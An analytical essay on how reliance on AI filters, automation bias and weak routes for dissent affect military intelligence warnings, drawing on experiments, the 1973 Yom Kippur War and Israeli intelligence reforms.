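Anomaly detection can partly make up for the lack of past examples of a new kind of attack, because it requires only a record of normal behaviour. The 8200 officers describe software that tracks a target's behaviour over time and picks out the dates when the target departed from its usual pattern, so analysts can concentrate on those dates instead of going through hundreds of data points by hand. In principle, this could reveal preparations for an entirely new kind of attack.

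Anomaly detectors also raise false alarms, however, because most departures from a pattern are innocent. A patient enemy can also make preparations look normal. If troops drill near a border every month, the gathering before a real attack may look like another drill. Amir Oren, an Israeli columnist, similarly argues that with any pattern people feed into a system, errors of interpretation can continue "until the deviation sets off an alarm".

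Oren's example is the war of October 1973, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. About five months earlier, similar intelligence reports had set off the same debate. Eli Zeira, then head of Israeli military intelligence, correctly predicted that Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, would not go to war. He made the same prediction in October and was wrong. A program trained on the earlier episode might well have classified the October signs as another false alarm. But Zeira made the mistake without a program, so the example does not show that people are better than software at recognising a break with the past.

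*AI Singularity and the Growing Risk of Surprise* (Finkel, 2020) reports that the IDF used a computer test to score officer cadets and staff college students on how well they noticed and responded to changes in an enemy's behaviour. Those who struggled received extra training.

Deception is harder still to catch, because the enemy adapts to whatever the filter is designed to detect. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, recalls a US training exercise in which he played on the enemy side. His team used software to watch a hotel's cameras for a member of the opposing team. The man left by a side exit with his head lowered and a simple disguise, and the software ranked that camera's footage below more confident matches from elsewhere. An analyst later rewound the footage by hand and recognised the man's uneven walk, but only because another sensor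 had suggested that he had gone and so shown where to look. Talbert offers this as an illustration and does not claim that it proves a general rule.

Software does better than people at long, dull searches for objects that keep looking the same. The NZ Herald describes a program that learned to recognise a type of fabric Hamas used to hide the digging for buried rockets, and searched thousands of satellite photographs for it. Other tools found tiny changes in years of images of Gaza that suggested a new tunnel or a buried launcher. A former officer said that such tools did a week's work in 30 minutes. Findings like these can support a warning because they show what an enemy can do, but they give little indication of when it intends to act.

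People can also do serious harm by missing small changes. After a US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school killed more than 150 people in 2026, some critics blamed AI. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* instead blamed the people who compiled the target lists, saying they had overlooked subtle changes that AI would probably have caught. Nobody can confirm that AI would have caught them, but software does this kind of task well.

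### Reports that do not say where findings came from

In Israel, analysts could double-click on a prediction to see the information behind it, but commanders who read the daily reports on potential targets reportedly could not tell whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or a human source. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Post. He was not sure that even the person who prepared the report knew the difference.

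These reports lacked a provenance label, which shows whether a person, a machine or both produced a finding, and from what sources. Readers need this information because people and software make different kinds of mistake. According to +972 Magazine, the army knew that Lavender was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. Commanders can take that error rate into account only if they know that a name came from Lavender.

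Missing labels can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of an attack and then reads two findings, each ten times as likely to appear before an attack as in a quiet period. If the findings are independent, the chance rises to about 50 per cent. If both come from the same intercepted call, one through software and the other through an analyst who read the software's summary, the second adds nothing and the chance is about 9 per cent. If the reports don't label their sources, the commander cannot tell which figure is right.

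Labels also matter for human warnings. When an analyst's concern appears in the same format as a program's output, the commander cannot see that a particular person is worried, or whom to call. The former officials were describing reports on potential targets, so their account does not establish that written warnings about Hamas had the same fault. Their account is still consistent with their wider complaint that technological findings carried too much weight.

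Much intelligence now combines human and machine work, so labelling a report simply "human" or "machine" would often mislead. +972 Magazine reports that commanders in the West Bank could read intercepted conversations in Hebrew without knowing Arabic or going through Unit 8200's language centres. An officer's conclusion from such a machine translation is a human judgement, but it depends on the software's wording. It may be that no Arabic speaker has considered whether the original could mean something else.

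### The triage trap

Talbert uses the term "triage trap" for cases where alternatives disappear before anyone makes a choice. He distinguishes it from automation bias, in which a commander sees several possible targets and picks the wrong one because the software recommends it. In the triage trap, the software has already removed the other targets, and the commander can only approve or reject the one that remains. The equivalent in warning is a list of the ten threats ranked most urgent, when the real threat was ranked eleventh.

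Talbert uses the distinction to argue for different remedies. Teaching commanders to be sceptical may help them weigh a recommendation, but it does not bring back an option they have never seen. He contrasts the trap with two incidents in Iraq in 2003, when American Patriot missile crews had human observations that contradicted automated classifications but gave those observations too little weight, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

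Human staffs, too, have always removed options before commanders saw them. Binder did not hear of Jericho Wall while he headed the Operations Division, and no account attributes that to software. The 8200 officers describe a similar problem among analysts, who must choose which databases to search, how to word a query and how to narrow the results. Analysts often do this by intuition and "rules of thumb", and the officers thought the outcome was often poor. Talbert accepts that the failure is not new and argues that AI speeds up existing pressures.

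A report left out by a staff officer is as invisible to the commander as one left out by software. But the staff officer has usually at least glanced at it. He can change his mind the next morning or mention it to a colleague, and the commander can ask him what else came in. Nobody can do any of this with a message that software has passed over and no one has read.

Analysts who share a filter also miss the same messages. If five analysts search separately, each with a 50 per cent chance of overlooking a certain message, and their errors are independent, all five will overlook it about 3 per cent of the time. If they all rely on one filter that has a 50 per cent chance of missing it, they will all miss it half the time. The real gap is probably smaller, because colleagues share beliefs. Five analysts who all think that Hamas wants quiet may well discard the same report.

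In some respects, software filters reports better than staff officers do. It can record everything it left out, with the scores, and engineers can rerun the search with a lower threshold. Few staff officers list the reports they decided not to mention. An officer might also drop a report to protect their career because a general dislikes the subject, which software has no reason to do. But software that learns from analysts' feedback can still pick up their assumptions. If analysts keep marking reports of drills as unimportant, the software will rank similar reports lower. Analysts give no feedback on reports they never see, so the software may keep making the same omissions.

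Talbert's argument rests mainly on examples, including disputed press reports about Lavender, and he does not measure how often software hides options that a staff would have shown. His distinction between the trap and automation bias is also less sharp than he suggests. A commander who sees a single option can still ask what the software left out, but is less likely to ask after hearing "The AI already checked that", which Talbert considers among the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre.

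## Why people defer to a machine, including when it is silent

A commander who hears that the AI has already checked something has a fair reason to stop looking, because the software is usually right. That reliance becomes automation bias only when it goes too far. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice when the advice is right and the machine is more reliable than the alternative.

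An office can trust an automated filter too much and too little at the same time. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on language models that check software for security flaws, repeats an older distinction between over-reliance on automation and "disuse", which false alarms often cause. Staff whose filter raises 10,000 false alerts a day have good reason to doubt its alerts. They have even better reason to trust it when it raises no alert. The lenient filter described earlier misses one significant message for every 9.9 million it leaves unflagged. A reviewer who opened 1,000 unflagged messages a day at random would take 27 years, on average, to find one, and few people would keep checking for a week.

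### Errors of omission and commission

A commission error is acting on a machine's wrong advice, such as striking a house because a program wrongly scored its owner as a militant. An omission error is failing to act because the machine raised no alert. An analyst makes an omission error if they decide not to listen to the watermelon call because software classified it as a chat about fruit.

Warnings are usually missed through inaction. A wrongful strike leaves a recommendation, an approval and a damaged building for investigators to examine, but an unopened message attracts no attention until people look for it after an attack. An unopened message isn't always a sign of automation bias, since the analyst may have had no time to read it or the filter may have removed it before anyone could. The term fits best where a person had some chance to notice the danger but took the machine's silence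 as a reason not to look or not to speak.

Fear of blame may also push people towards inaction. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, even when the outcomes are the same. When the software flags nothing, an analyst who also stays quiet has an excuse if an attack comes, but one who raises a false alarm has to defend it alone.

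An analyst is sometimes right to be reassured when software raises no alert, because its silence can be evidence that no attack is coming. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 20 per cent. If missing an attack is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a warning is justified at anything above 10 per cent, so the analyst should issue one. Now suppose the software raises an alert before 90 per cent of attacks of a familiar kind and in 10 per cent of quiet periods, and it has raised none. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an attack drops to 2.7 per cent, and the analyst should not issue a warning.

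But if the enemy is preparing something new, the software might raise an alert before only 10 per cent of such attacks, no more often than in quiet periods. Its silence then carries no information, so the chance is still 20 per cent and the analyst should speak up. The display would look the same in both cases, so the analyst has to know which threats the software can recognise.

Language models complicate this because they can produce a written statement that there is nothing to report, rather than just giving no alert. An analyst who asks one to summarise a day's intercepts may read that they contain no sign of an attack. If the analyst believes it and does nothing, the mistake has features of both errors, because the advice was wrong and the result was inaction. Experiments in which people follow wrong answers are therefore relevant to warning, even though they do not test how people respond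 to silence.

In studies of older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlooked problems that the system failed to flag and also acted on its wrong advice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI. How strongly people deferred varied with the task, the interface and whether they had to answer for their decisions. Recent military experiments have focused on wrong advice, perhaps because it is easier to count the people who follow it.

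### Friend or enemy: the aircraft experiments

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports the largest of these experiments, which surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries in 2022. Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy by comparing its wing taper, wing tips and tail with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden.

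After each answer, most respondents received advice from a supposed teammate and could change their answer. The teammate was either a human analyst or an AI algorithm. It either had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and its advice was right or wrong at random. Combining these three factors gives eight treatments. A ninth group, the control, received no advice and could not revise their answers.

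People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. It was 20 per cent among those with the least background, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

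The curve shows differences in reliance more than differences in error, because changing an answer is right when the advice is correct. Its far end also rests on few people, as the average score for AI background was 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 respondents answered both questions on AI knowledge correctly. Skill at the task mattered too, with people who got every practice round right changing their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

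In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They recruited them by emailing 529 cadets on a compulsory international relations course and offering a tiny amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The paper gives two different sets of switching rates, and in both the cadets changed their minds much less often than the civilians. The rates are 23 per cent for the civilians and 14 per cent for the cadets in its tables, but 11.6 and 6.5 per cent in its text, and the paper doesn't explain the gap. The table figures are safer to use because the tables give the number of rounds covered and their civilian rate matches that of the full 2022 survey.

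| | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer after advice | 23% | 14% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easier rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Kept their answer when AI advice was right, as a share of easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The rows on right and wrong advice cover only the easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. The figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent understate how often people followed bad advice, because the totals behind them appear to include rounds in which the advice was good. The adjusted figures leave those rounds out and allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores, background in AI and attitudes to it. Allowing for the margin of error, they range from 4.4 to 12.1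 per cent for the cadets and from 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the civilians. These ranges are wide but do not overlap.

Kahn and colleagues treat the last row as a measure of algorithm aversion and conclude that it was far more common than automation bias in both groups. That conclusion is doubtful, because their totals of 1,592 and 516 rounds are close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice. The 45 per cent therefore probably includes many people who had answered correctly, then received matching advice from the AI, and so had nothing to reject. They acknowledge that someone may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

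The most encouraging result is that the cadets changed their answer more often when the teammate was described as extensively tested (8.5 per cent of the time) than when it was described as still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the teammate was human or AI made almost no difference to them. The civilians responded about equally to tested and untested advice. Only the paper's text gives this breakdown, and the percentages there are lower, so they are useful here just for comparison.

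West Point teaches its cadets about AI. The result fits the idea that this teaching helps but cannot establish it, because the two surveys took place three years apart and chatbots became part of everyday life in between. Kahn and colleagues argue that the comparison is still fair because the aircraft task does not depend on knowledge of technology, though they accept that some of the cadets' greater familiarity with AI comes from those three years. The cadets were also better at the task from the start, with 77 per cent correct during practice compared with 52 per cent in the other survey, although the adjusted figures allow for this.

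Cadets are also not intelligence analysts. Each aircraft in the experiment had a correct label, which a person could find by comparing three shapes with a guide. An analyst judging whether Hamas means to attack has no such guide and may wait months to learn the answer. The test took a median of 12 minutes, too little time for anyone to get used to a system that is nearly always right.

For warning, the experiment's main limit is that it measures only commission errors, in which people follow wrong advice. Respondents in the control condition gave one answer and moved on, so the experiment could not show whether a machine's silence made them less careful. The cadets' better resistance to wrong advice may or may not extend to dangers the machine does not flag.

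### Deference to language models

Newer experiments have tested chatbots, which explain their answers in fluent prose. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. It distinguishes this from deliberately handing over a task, as people do with a calculator. In three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer and a right one that takes more thought.

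Most participants could consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as often as they liked. The researchers used hidden instructions to make it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer, with a confident explanation, to others. Because they controlled its errors, the model's age matters less than it would in a test of ability.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0 per cent when its answer was right and 31.5 per cent when its answer was wrong, although they consulted it on only about half the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer 79.8 per cent of the time.

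The 79.8 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence because the chatbot's wrong answers were the ones that people tend to give anyway. People working alone got 45.8 per cent of the puzzles right, while those given the faulty help got 31.5 per cent right. That difference is better evidence of harm because it accounts for the mistakes people make without help.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65 to 77 per cent, even though about half its answers were wrong. It did not fall significantly when they happened to receive more wrong answers. A commander who asks a reviewer "Are you sure?" may therefore learn little about how carefully the reviewer checked. In the third experiment, however, more confident answers were somewhat more likely to be right.

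Time pressure made it harder for people to correct the chatbot's wrong answers. In the second experiment, some people had 30 seconds for each puzzle. They followed wrong answers about as often as people without a time limit, 72.3 per cent of the time compared with 74.6, but those who rejected a wrong answer had less time to find the right one. Across the three experiments, people under time pressure replaced a wrong answer with the correct one in only 6.2 per cent of cases. Reviewers who vet a target in a few minutes may likewise have enough time to doubt the machine but too little to work out what is true.

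In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants 20 cents for each correct answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3 per cent of the time, compared with 20.0 per cent for other participants. The improvement is large, but they still followed more than half of the wrong answers. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the feedback. Intelligence work seldom offers immediate feedback, and is least likely to offer it on messages that nobody opened.

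Wrong advice may also discourage people from admitting ignorance. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when participants had an incentive to be accurate. When a superior wants reassurance, an analyst's "I don't know" can be useful because it leaves the question open and gives a reason to collect more intelligence.

Professional experience does not guarantee better results. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025) describes work in which Alex Moehring gave AI to fact-checkers and radiologists and got disappointing results. Poor results alone do not establish automation bias, because professionals can also lose the benefit of AI by ignoring good advice.

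*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, argues that analysts may give too much weight to AI assessments because the assessments sound authoritative. It adds that generative models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses, and that analysts may spread a false sense of understanding when they share their work. These arguments are plausible, and the Wharton results support the first, but no published experiment appears to have measured how strongly they apply to working intelligence analysts.

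### Patriot and the *Vincennes*

Experiments with volunteers leave out the orders, drills and habits that shape whom soldiers trust. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, examine these by comparing two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar, help identify them, and can fire without a human order if their crews allow it. Although the systems are similar, the Army and Navy taught their crews to use them very differently.

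The Army preferred to run Patriot automatically because a crew may have very little time to stop a ballistic missile. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War gave crews more reason to trust it. In 2003, Patriot units in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft that the system had misidentified, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in a semi-automatic mode, and the human in the loop made a commission error by confirming the wrong target.

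Responsibility for the Patriot incidents extended beyond the crews. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed the incidents in 2005 and found a chain of human and machine failures. It criticised Patriot's displays and software as well as the way the Army operated the system. Operators who rely too much on a machine may be following their organisation's official guidance.

The Navy put more weight on human judgement. Several sailors helped identify each radar contact, and they could do it by hand even when AEGIS was in an automatic mode. When the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, AEGIS had correctly identified it as a civilian aircraft climbing after take-off, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, intelligence had suggested an attack that weekend, and the USS *Stark* had been attacked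 only a year earlier.

The *Vincennes* is the standard military example of algorithm aversion, but that label fits only if the crew took in the system's correct output. In the West Point study, Kahn and colleagues write that the crew rejected it. The 2024 paper, which shares an author with that study, says more cautiously that the crew "did not seem to recognize the information". If they never took it in, stress and confusion would explain the disaster better than distrust of the machine.

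The evidence that the Navy had taught its crews to be sceptical is also weaker than it looks. The 2024 paper quotes a training manual that warns of faulty identification equipment and tells sailors to treat a contact as an enemy if it doesn't reply correctly and they have little time. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the shooting, so it may not reflect what the crew had learned.

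In both disasters the crew had a contact on the screen and had to decide whether to fire. A civilian case is closer to the position of an analyst who contradicts a machine. Kahn and colleagues recount in the 2024 paper how the UK Post Office relied on faulty accounting software, which led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters, the people who run local branches. Despite substantial evidence of errors, the Post Office preferred to believe that hundreds of them were thieves. The software was not AI and the failure was largely managerial, but the case still clearly shows an institution trusting a machine's record over the people who said it was wrong. Ordinary deference to superiors can make this tendency worse.

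### Why reliable software gets less scrutiny

More accurate software gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, but it also gives them fewer reasons to check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If mistakes turn up once in a thousand items rather than once in five, a reviewer may go for weeks without finding any and begin to feel that checking is wasted effort.

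Even people who know a system's limits can become careless. Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, tried out the company's Autopilot, which assists drivers, who are still supposed to pay attention. He admitted driving past his exits because he was busy with emails and calls.

An experiment with professional recruiters suggests that deference to a machine can cancel the benefit of better software. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes how Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters 44 CVs each for a software engineering job. Some had help from an AI that was about 85 per cent accurate, others from one about 75 per cent accurate, and they knew which they had. Those with the less accurate AI performed better, apparently because they were less inclined to accept its recommendations automatically.

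People are also less likely to check a machine's output when checking takes more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with help from an AI. They were less likely to correct its mistakes if correcting them took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Searching unflagged intelligence takes much more effort, because the analyst has to find a mistake before correcting it.

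### A check that is not independent

Armies keep a person in the loop partly on the assumption that a human and a machine will catch each other's mistakes. How well this works depends on whether the person looks for threats independently. Let *m* be the share of threats that the machine misses, *h* the share that a person working alone misses, and *s* the share of the machine's silences that the person accepts without looking further. If someone acts on every alert, the share of threats that they miss together is

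m × [s + (1 − s) × h].

If a machine misses 10 per cent of threats and a person misses 30 per cent, together they miss 3 per cent when the person always looks independently. If the person instead accepts the machine's silence 80 per cent of the time, they miss 8.6 per cent.

Suppose the machine misses 100 out of 1,000 threats. An independent reviewer catches 70 of those and leaves 30. The deferential reviewer lets 80 pass unexamined, checks the other 20 and catches 14, which leaves 86. An army that planned on an independent check would miss almost three times as many threats as it expected.

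The 80 per cent figure is an illustration. It is close to the rate at which the Wharton participants followed wrong answers, but no experiment has measured how often analysts accept a machine's silence. The formula also assumes that the threats the machine misses are no harder than others for the person to spot. In practice, a well-disguised threat may fool both. If the person misses 60 per cent of the threats that get past the machine, the pair miss 6 per cent of all threats when the person checks independently, and 9.2 per cent when the person defers 80 per cent of the time.

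Despite the recruiters' experience, a more accurate machine can still be the better choice for an army. Suppose a better machine misses only 5 per cent of threats, but people trust it enough to accept its silence 95 per cent of the time. The reviewer now catches fewer than four in every hundred of the machine's misses, compared with 14 with the older machine. But the machine and reviewer together miss only 4.8 per cent of all threats, because the machine leaves fewer to catch. The older machine and its reviewer would do as well only if the reviewer accepted its silence about a quarter of the time or less.

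On familiar threats, then, even a deferential reviewer with a good machine does far better than a person alone, who would miss 30 per cent. The comparison changes for a kind of attack that the machine has no examples of. Suppose the machine misses 90 per cent of those attacks, while a person alone still misses 30 per cent.

| Share of threats missed | Person alone | With machine, independent check | With machine, silence accepted 80% of the time |
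|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind of attack | 30% | 3% | 8.6% |
| New kind of attack | 30% | 27% | 77% |

Deferring to the machine makes people more likely to miss a new kind of attack, because they stop looking for something the machine could not have found. A person who still looks independently is no worse at noticing such an attack with the machine than without it. With these figures, a deferential reviewer does better than a person alone only if the machine misses fewer than about 35 per cent of the threats in question.

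An army could easily overlook this loss because the software reduces the total number of missed threats. If 95 of every 100 threats are familiar and five are new, a person who defers to the software misses about 12, compared with 30 for a person working alone. But the person who defers misses about four of the five new threats, while the person working alone would miss one or two.

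## How junior analysts went over their superiors' heads, and how those routes weakened

An analyst who keeps looking for new dangers while colleagues rely on the software still has to persuade a superior. Israeli intelligence had this problem in 1973, decades before it used machine learning. It later gave analysts several ways to bypass a superior who would not listen, though none worked as well as supporters had hoped.

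### The warnings of October 1973

Lieutenant Benjamin Siman-Tov tracked enemy units for the intelligence staff of Israel's Southern Command. On 1 October 1973, he gave his superior, Lieutenant Colonel David Gedaliah, a paper about the Egyptian troops gathering along the Suez Canal, and two days later he gave him another. Siman-Tov thought Egypt was preparing to attack, but Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, thought the troops were there for a large exercise. Gedaliah agreed with Aman and held the papers back, so Aman's leaders never saw them. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, and more than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

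In the 1976 article *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, Avi Shlaim asked why Israel misread Arab intentions even though it had ample and accurate intelligence on enemy movements. Much of the answer lies in the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it could counter Israel's air force, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this belief "the conception".

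By 5 October, five of the six senior analysts who covered Egypt and Syria in Aman's research branch no longer accepted this and thought war was certain or highly likely. None of the ministers and commanders who depended on Aman's reports knew that.

Disagreeing could also bring punishment. An intelligence officer was reprimanded for warning shortly before the war that Syria would attack, according to declassified records described in Keinon's *Protocols show officer reprimanded for '73 warning*.

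Warnings also got stuck at the top of Aman. Nearly 24 hours before the attack, its director, Eli Zeira, received an urgent message that Egypt and Syria were about to strike. The Times of Israel reports that he kept it from the government for more than ten hours. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry, found that Zeira was ready to make himself the "final judge in matters of intelligence". *Surprise Attack* (Chorev, 1996), a paper by an Israeli colonel, quotes that finding and also gives Zeira's defence. He said he served the chief of staff best by giving him the clearest and sharpest estimate possible, and accepted that any mistake would then be just as clear. A busy commander may well want a single sharp estimate, but it doesn't show him that five of six specialists disagree with it.

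If Siman-Tov had been able to go over Gedaliah's head to Zeira, it would probably have made no difference, because Zeira already had stronger evidence and discounted it. The chief of staff, David Elazar, might have been a better person to warn, because he had acted against Aman's assessment before. During the false alarm five months earlier, he had ordered a partial mobilisation although Aman expected no war. Critics called the mobilisation costly and unnecessary, which may have made him less willing to overrule Aman in October.

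The navy handled a similar warning differently. As Oren recounts in *Whatever Happened to Alternative Views in Intelligence Analysis?* (2022), the head of naval intelligence noticed unusual movements by Egyptian ships. On the eve of the war he warned the fleet with the approval of the navy's commander, who had the power to act and was the only superior he had to convince.

Technology also contributed to the failure, although it collected information rather than analysing it. Aman had secret listening devices that apparently gave it access to sensitive Egyptian communications. Zeira told the commission that such sources were his insurance in case the analysts were wrong. Aman switched the devices on for only a few hours in the days before the war and heard nothing unusual, which its leaders took as further support for the conception. Yoel Ben-Porat, who commanded the unit now called 8200,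 had assured Prime Minister Golda Meir in 1972 that the devices would warn of an attack. In October 1973 he disagreed with Aman's estimate but could not change it.

The case shows that, even without AI, leaders can feel reassured when a machine gives no warning and ignore people who are worried. The same kind of failure in 2023 would therefore not by itself show that AI was to blame.

### What the Agranat Commission changed

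The commission, headed by Chief Justice Shimon Agranat, recommended removing Zeira, Gedaliah and two other senior intelligence officers from their posts. It also wanted to end Aman's monopoly on national assessments by strengthening analysis in the Mossad (Israel's foreign intelligence service), the Foreign Ministry and the army's regional commands. It recommended that Aman set up a body for critical thinking and that the prime minister have an intelligence adviser.

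The adviser's post never became established. Kuperwasser writes that the intelligence agencies opposed it and made clear they would isolate anyone who held it. Prime ministers did not want it either, because they thought a go-between would disrupt their close relationship with the agencies.

The other agencies gained analysts, but this would not have helped Siman-Tov much. He worked for a regional command, so giving the regional commands a stronger voice would have strengthened the voice of Gedaliah, his superior. Rival agencies are useful when one of them has reached a different conclusion, but a junior officer whose superior has rejected his paper needs a way past that superior.

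Oren is sceptical of the reforms for other reasons. He points out that alternative assessments existed before 1973 and that politicians prefer clear judgements. He says that ideally intelligence chiefs would always bring a dissenting subordinate to their briefings, but he dismisses this as impractical. Having more agencies doesn't guarantee a better answer either. Several American agencies assessed Iraq's weapons programmes before the 2003 war, and all of them were wrong.

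The commission's criticism also changed what analysts were willing to say. When Syria seemed to be preparing another attack soon after the war, Zeira's successor, Shlomo Gazit, gave the defence minister 18 options, according to Oren. Oren thinks Gazit was afraid of looking recklessly optimistic. A warning is easy to miss among 18 options, even if an investigator could later find it there. Amos Yadlin, a later director of Aman, said in 2013 that the trauma of 1973 had made analysts hesitant and overcautious in their conclusions.

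### The price of speaking up

The threshold for warning described earlier took for granted that somebody would respond to an alert. An analyst also has to consider whether anyone will listen, and what the attempt will cost. Let p be the chance, in the analyst's view, that the danger is real, and h the chance that the warning reaches someone who acts on it. Let B be how much the analyst values preventing the harm, and C the personal cost of speaking up in time, goodwill and career prospects. Speaking up is worthwhile when phB is greater than C, which means when

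p > C / (hB).

Suppose B is 100, C is 2 and h is one half. The analyst should speak up about any danger that has more than a 4 per cent chance of being real. If the chance of being heard falls to a quarter and C doubles, the threshold rises to 16 per cent. Because the two effects multiply, a modest loss of access and a modest increase in risk can together silence many warnings. If C is 5 and the chance of being heard is 5 per cent, even an analyst who is certain of an attack would gain nothing on balance by speaking up.

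Few people make this calculation consciously, and some will speak up out of duty whatever the consequences. The formula is still useful for judging a route for dissent. A good route lowers C by protecting the sender or raises h by reaching someone who can act.

### Four ways to dissent in Aman

In his 2007 paper, Kuperwasser, who headed Aman's Research Division until June 2006, described the devil's advocate office, the different-opinion memo and the slogan "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action". He had a reason to present these safeguards favourably, because he was answering critics who said that military conformity stifled dissent and that a civilian body should produce national assessments. The fourth route, direct warnings by junior staff in Unit 8200, is known mainly from former officers who spoke to the Washington Post.

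| Route | Who may use it | Who receives the message | What protects the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate office | Its own staff | Aman's director and all major decision makers | An official duty to disagree, and a good reputation among analysts |
| Different-opinion memo | Any Aman analyst | Kuperwasser names no particular reader | An understanding that senior officers do not criticise the writer |
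| "Freedom of opinion, discipline in action" | Everyone in Aman | Colleagues and superiors | Custom |
| Direct warning | Unit 8200's analysts, including junior ones | Senior commanders | Custom |

Gazit created the devil's advocate office after the 1973 war, and since the mid-1980s its head has reported directly to Aman's director. Its officers write papers arguing against other departments' assessments. They also write about sudden changes for the worse that the defence establishment thinks unlikely, so the office is the best placed of the four to imagine a new kind of attack. Its memos also go to decision makers outside Aman, so a director like Zeira cannot easily keep them to himself.

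A junior analyst elsewhere, though, can use the office only indirectly, by trying to interest its staff, who choose what to write. Much of the staff's work also starts from finished assessments, so they may never learn of a warning that a superior left out.

David Sternberg, David Siman-Tov and Doron Matza studied the office's history in a 2023 Hebrew book, with access to internal Aman documents, and found other weaknesses. (This Siman-Tov is the researcher who wrote about Aman's translators, not the lieutenant of 1973.) Kobi Michael summarises their findings in *Intelligence Supervision*, a review published in January 2024 by Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS). The office's job is to sow doubt, which strains its relations with the Research Division. If the division's analysts then leave the office's staff out of their discussions, the office's criticism arrives late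 or misses what people have already said. Its staff also struggle to challenge assessments that are vague or that mix several arguments together.

The three researchers recommend a middle course between confrontation and dialogue. Dialogue keeps the critics informed and makes analysts less defensive, but critics who depend on goodwill for their information may soften what they write. The book also found that the office was most effective when Aman's director trusted its head, though the directors who most need challenging may be the least inclined to give that trust.

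The different-opinion memo is open to far more people, since any analyst may use one to dispute their own department's conclusions. Kuperwasser writes that senior officers did not criticise those who did, but he adds in a footnote that analysts did not write the memos regularly. He suggests that the official assessment may already have contained their views, because drafting it involved bringing together various opinions.

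He may be right, but analysts may also have doubted the promise of protection or expected a memo to change nothing. The head of the Research Division is badly placed to know which explanation is true, because an analyst who fears senior officers is unlikely to tell him so. He made the remark more than 13 years before Sariel took command of Unit 8200, so Sariel's reforms did not cause the memos' disuse.

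The memo is also best suited to an analyst who reads the same evidence as the department but draws a different conclusion. A listener in Unit 8200 who hears something strange on a telephone line may have no departmental conclusion to dispute. Siman-Tov, too, was outside the research branch, so a right to criticise its assessments might not have covered him.

The slogan applies more widely but is less precise. It implies that people in Aman may argue freely but must then carry out their superiors' decisions. Sending an unrequested warning to a general is both an opinion and an action, so a superior who dislikes it can treat it as indiscipline. In 1996, more than 20 years after the war, Chorev was still urging the intelligence community to protect sceptical junior analysts who raise doubts. His advice was general and does not prove that Aman was punishing them. But in 2023, even the head of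 the Research Division got clearance before trying to write to the prime minister.

Unit 8200's "culture of warning" rested on an informal custom that, according to the NZ Herald, let junior analysts bypass their immediate superiors. Israeli journalist Ben Caspit, who has interviewed every living former commander of the unit, told the Post that no technology can replace "the guy who screams, 'Listen, this is dangerous'".

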